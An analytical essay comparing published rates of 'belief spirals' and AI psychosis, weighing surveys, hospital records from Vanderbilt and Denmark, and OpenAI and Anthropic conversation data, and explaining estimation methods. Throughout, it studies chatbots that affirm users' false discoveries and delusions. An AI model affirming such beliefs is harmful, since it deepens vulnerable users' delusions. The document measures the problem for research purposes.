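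Interviewing only the people who answered yes to a survey can't recover the cases who answered no. Someone who is still convinced of a discovery has no reason to report a false belief. In reports to the Human Line Project, Morrin and colleagues found a loss of insight in 60% of accounts by relatives and others, but in only 22% of accounts by the affected people. They think that people without insight may not recognize or report their delusions, although relatives may also be describing more severe cases. A survey could avoid part of the problem by asking neutral questions, such as whether a chatbot had helped the person make an important discovery, and having an interviewer judge whether the belief is false.

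In July 2025, Buck and Maheux surveyed 1,003 Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They published the results in 2026 as *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*. They excluded 44 people who failed an attention check and seven who left too many questions blank. Of the remaining 952 people, 846 had used generative AI. A standard screening questionnaire for early symptoms of psychosis put 241 of these users at elevated risk, although only a clinician can confirm that.

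The users then rated 16 statements about AI, and the researchers counted "agree" and "strongly agree" as endorsement.

| Statement | Elevated risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|
| AI can reveal that I am a special, unique or powerful person | 28.2% | 8.8% |
| AI communicates things that only I can understand | 25.3% | 7.6% |
| I have discovered hidden or secret truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
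| AI gives me facts about how others are working to harm me | 17.0% | 3.1% |
| AI is basically a way for powerful people to try to run the world | 30.7% | 14.7% |

People at elevated risk also had about two and a half times the odds of using chatbots several times a day. Buck and Maheux acknowledge that they can't tell from the survey whether chatbots cause symptoms or people with symptoms are drawn to chatbots.

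These percentages also don't measure belief spirals. Across both groups, 7.7% of users said they had discovered hidden or secret truths through AI, a rate more than 600 times the one in Alexander's survey. But agreeing with a statement doesn't show that the belief is firm, that it grew over a series of exchanges, or that a chatbot affirmed it. Some people may have meant that they had learned something surprising about history. The statement about powerful people is arguably a political opinion. And 4.4% of the original sample failed the attention checks, so some people who passed probably also answered carelessly.

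No general-population survey published in 2026 appears to have counted spirals. Larger surveys have measured how people use chatbots or what they think of them. Moore and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of American adults had used AI for companionship, and an estimate that 8% of British adults use it for emotional purposes every week. In June 2026 the Pew Research Center asked a nationally representative panel of 3,488 American adults whether chatbots help or hurt people who use them for support. *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) reports that 39% thought chatbots mostly hurt lonely people and 19% thought they mostly helped.

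If the rate were 1 in 10,000, a panel of that size would probably contain no cases. But if its members know 150 people each, they know more than 500,000 people between them, and at the rate in Alexander's survey they would report about 65 cases. Adding his question to such a panel, with a time limit and some rarer calibration groups, would cost little and remove the doubt about his readership.

### The multiplier method

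The multiplier method divides a count of some recorded event by the share of cases that lead to that event. If clinics record 300 cases in a year, and a separate survey finds that clinics record 6% of people in a spiral, the estimate is 300 / 0.06 = 5,000 people. The Bristol researchers used this method when they divided drug deaths by a death rate.

Nobody has a reliable estimate of the share of belief spirals that end in suicide. Four of the 185 reports to the Human Line Project, or 2.2%, describe a suicide. Suppose a country's coroners linked 20 suicides in a year to belief spirals. Dividing 20 by that share gives about 925 cases. But bereaved families are probably much more likely than others to send in a report, and if the real share were 0.2%, the estimate would be 10,000.

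A national total could also come from local ones. *Summarizing methods for estimating population size for key populations* describes the workbook method, in which officials collect regional figures, fill any gaps with data from the most similar region, and report a range. For belief spirals, officials would fill nearly every gap with figures from two hospital systems.

### The published rates side by side

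The table gives the main published rates for belief spirals, AI psychosis and related signs. The range for Buck and Maheux combines their two risk groups and runs from the least to the most endorsed statement.

| Source | Rate | Case definition | Population | Period | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Astral Codex Ten, loose | 0.012% | Signs of AI psychosis that a respondent knew about | People close to the blog's readers | Up to 2025, treated as one year | People |
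| Astral Codex Ten, strict | 0.001% | New psychosis with no known risk factor | People close to the blog's readers | Up to 2025, treated as one year | People |
| Vanderbilt | 0.013% | Psychotic disorder, with notes of chatbot use that made it worse | Patients in mental health care | December 2022 to April 2026 | Patients |
| Central Denmark, delusions | 0.02% | Notes suggesting that chatbot use worsened delusions | Psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Patients |
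| Central Denmark, any harm | 0.07% | Notes suggesting any harm to mental health | Psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Patients |
| OpenAI, users | 0.07% | Possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania | ChatGPT users | One week in 2025 | Users |
| OpenAI, messages | 0.01% | The same signs | ChatGPT messages | 2025, length not stated | Messages |
| Anthropic, severe | 0.076% | Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | Claude conversations | One week in December 2025 | Conversations |
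| Anthropic, moderate or severe | 0.48% | Moderate or severe potential to do so | Claude conversations | One week in December 2025 | Conversations |
| Anthropic, actual distortion | 0.048% | Signs that distortion had occurred | Claude conversations | One week in December 2025 | Conversations |
| Buck and Maheux | 5.9% to 19.3% | Agreement with a delusion-like statement about AI | American AI users aged 18 to 25 | No period, asked in July 2025 | Respondents |

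Several of these numbers are similar, but similarity alone doesn't confirm them. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, write that Vanderbilt's 0.013% of patients "converges" with OpenAI's figures of 0.07% of users and 0.01% of messages. Vanderbilt's figure is closer to the one for messages, but a share of messages can't confirm a share of patients.

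The comparison with users fails because Vanderbilt's 28 patients appeared over about 40 months, while OpenAI's figure covers a single week. Symptoms lasted a median of four months in reports to the Human Line Project. If that held at Vanderbilt, about three of the 28 would have had symptoms in a typical week, or 0.0013% of the 215,712 patients. OpenAI's weekly figure is more than 50 times as high. There are good reasons for a gap, since OpenAI counts people whose illness has nothing to do with chatbots and Vanderbilt counts only cases that clinicians wrote down, but the two figures still do not agree.

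The Danish figure for any harm is 0.07%, the same as OpenAI's, but it includes eating disorders and suicidal thoughts and covers nearly three years of psychiatric care instead of a week of ordinary use. The narrower Danish figure of 0.02% comes from the same notes and uses a definition closer to OpenAI's, yet it would have seemed to conflict with OpenAI's figure.

Vanderbilt's 0.013% is almost identical to Alexander's 0.012%, but a psychiatric service should find AI psychosis far more often than a survey of friends and relatives does. About a third of the cases that Alexander's respondents described involved people who already had a psychotic illness. If 3% of the respondents' contacts had such an illness, the survey implies a rate of about 1 in 840 among those contacts, nearly ten times the rate for everyone. Vanderbilt's records therefore probably miss many cases, or the survey's rate is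 too high, or both.

The strict rates are close as well. Bergson and colleagues classed three of the 28 patients as catalyst cases, in which the chatbot set off psychosis in someone previously healthy. None of the 28 were co-author cases, and one fitted no category. Three in 215,712 is about 1 in 72,000, compared with Alexander's 1 in 100,000. But three patients and six second-hand stories are too few to support either rate, and one more catalyst case at Vanderbilt would have raised its rate by a third.

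Agreement between two estimates would be stronger evidence if the methods measured the same thing and were likely to have different errors. Researchers could ask one random sample of adults about people they know and interview another about themselves, using the same case definition and the same 12 months. The first survey would miss people who hide a spiral, and the second would miss many who still believe what the chatbot told them.
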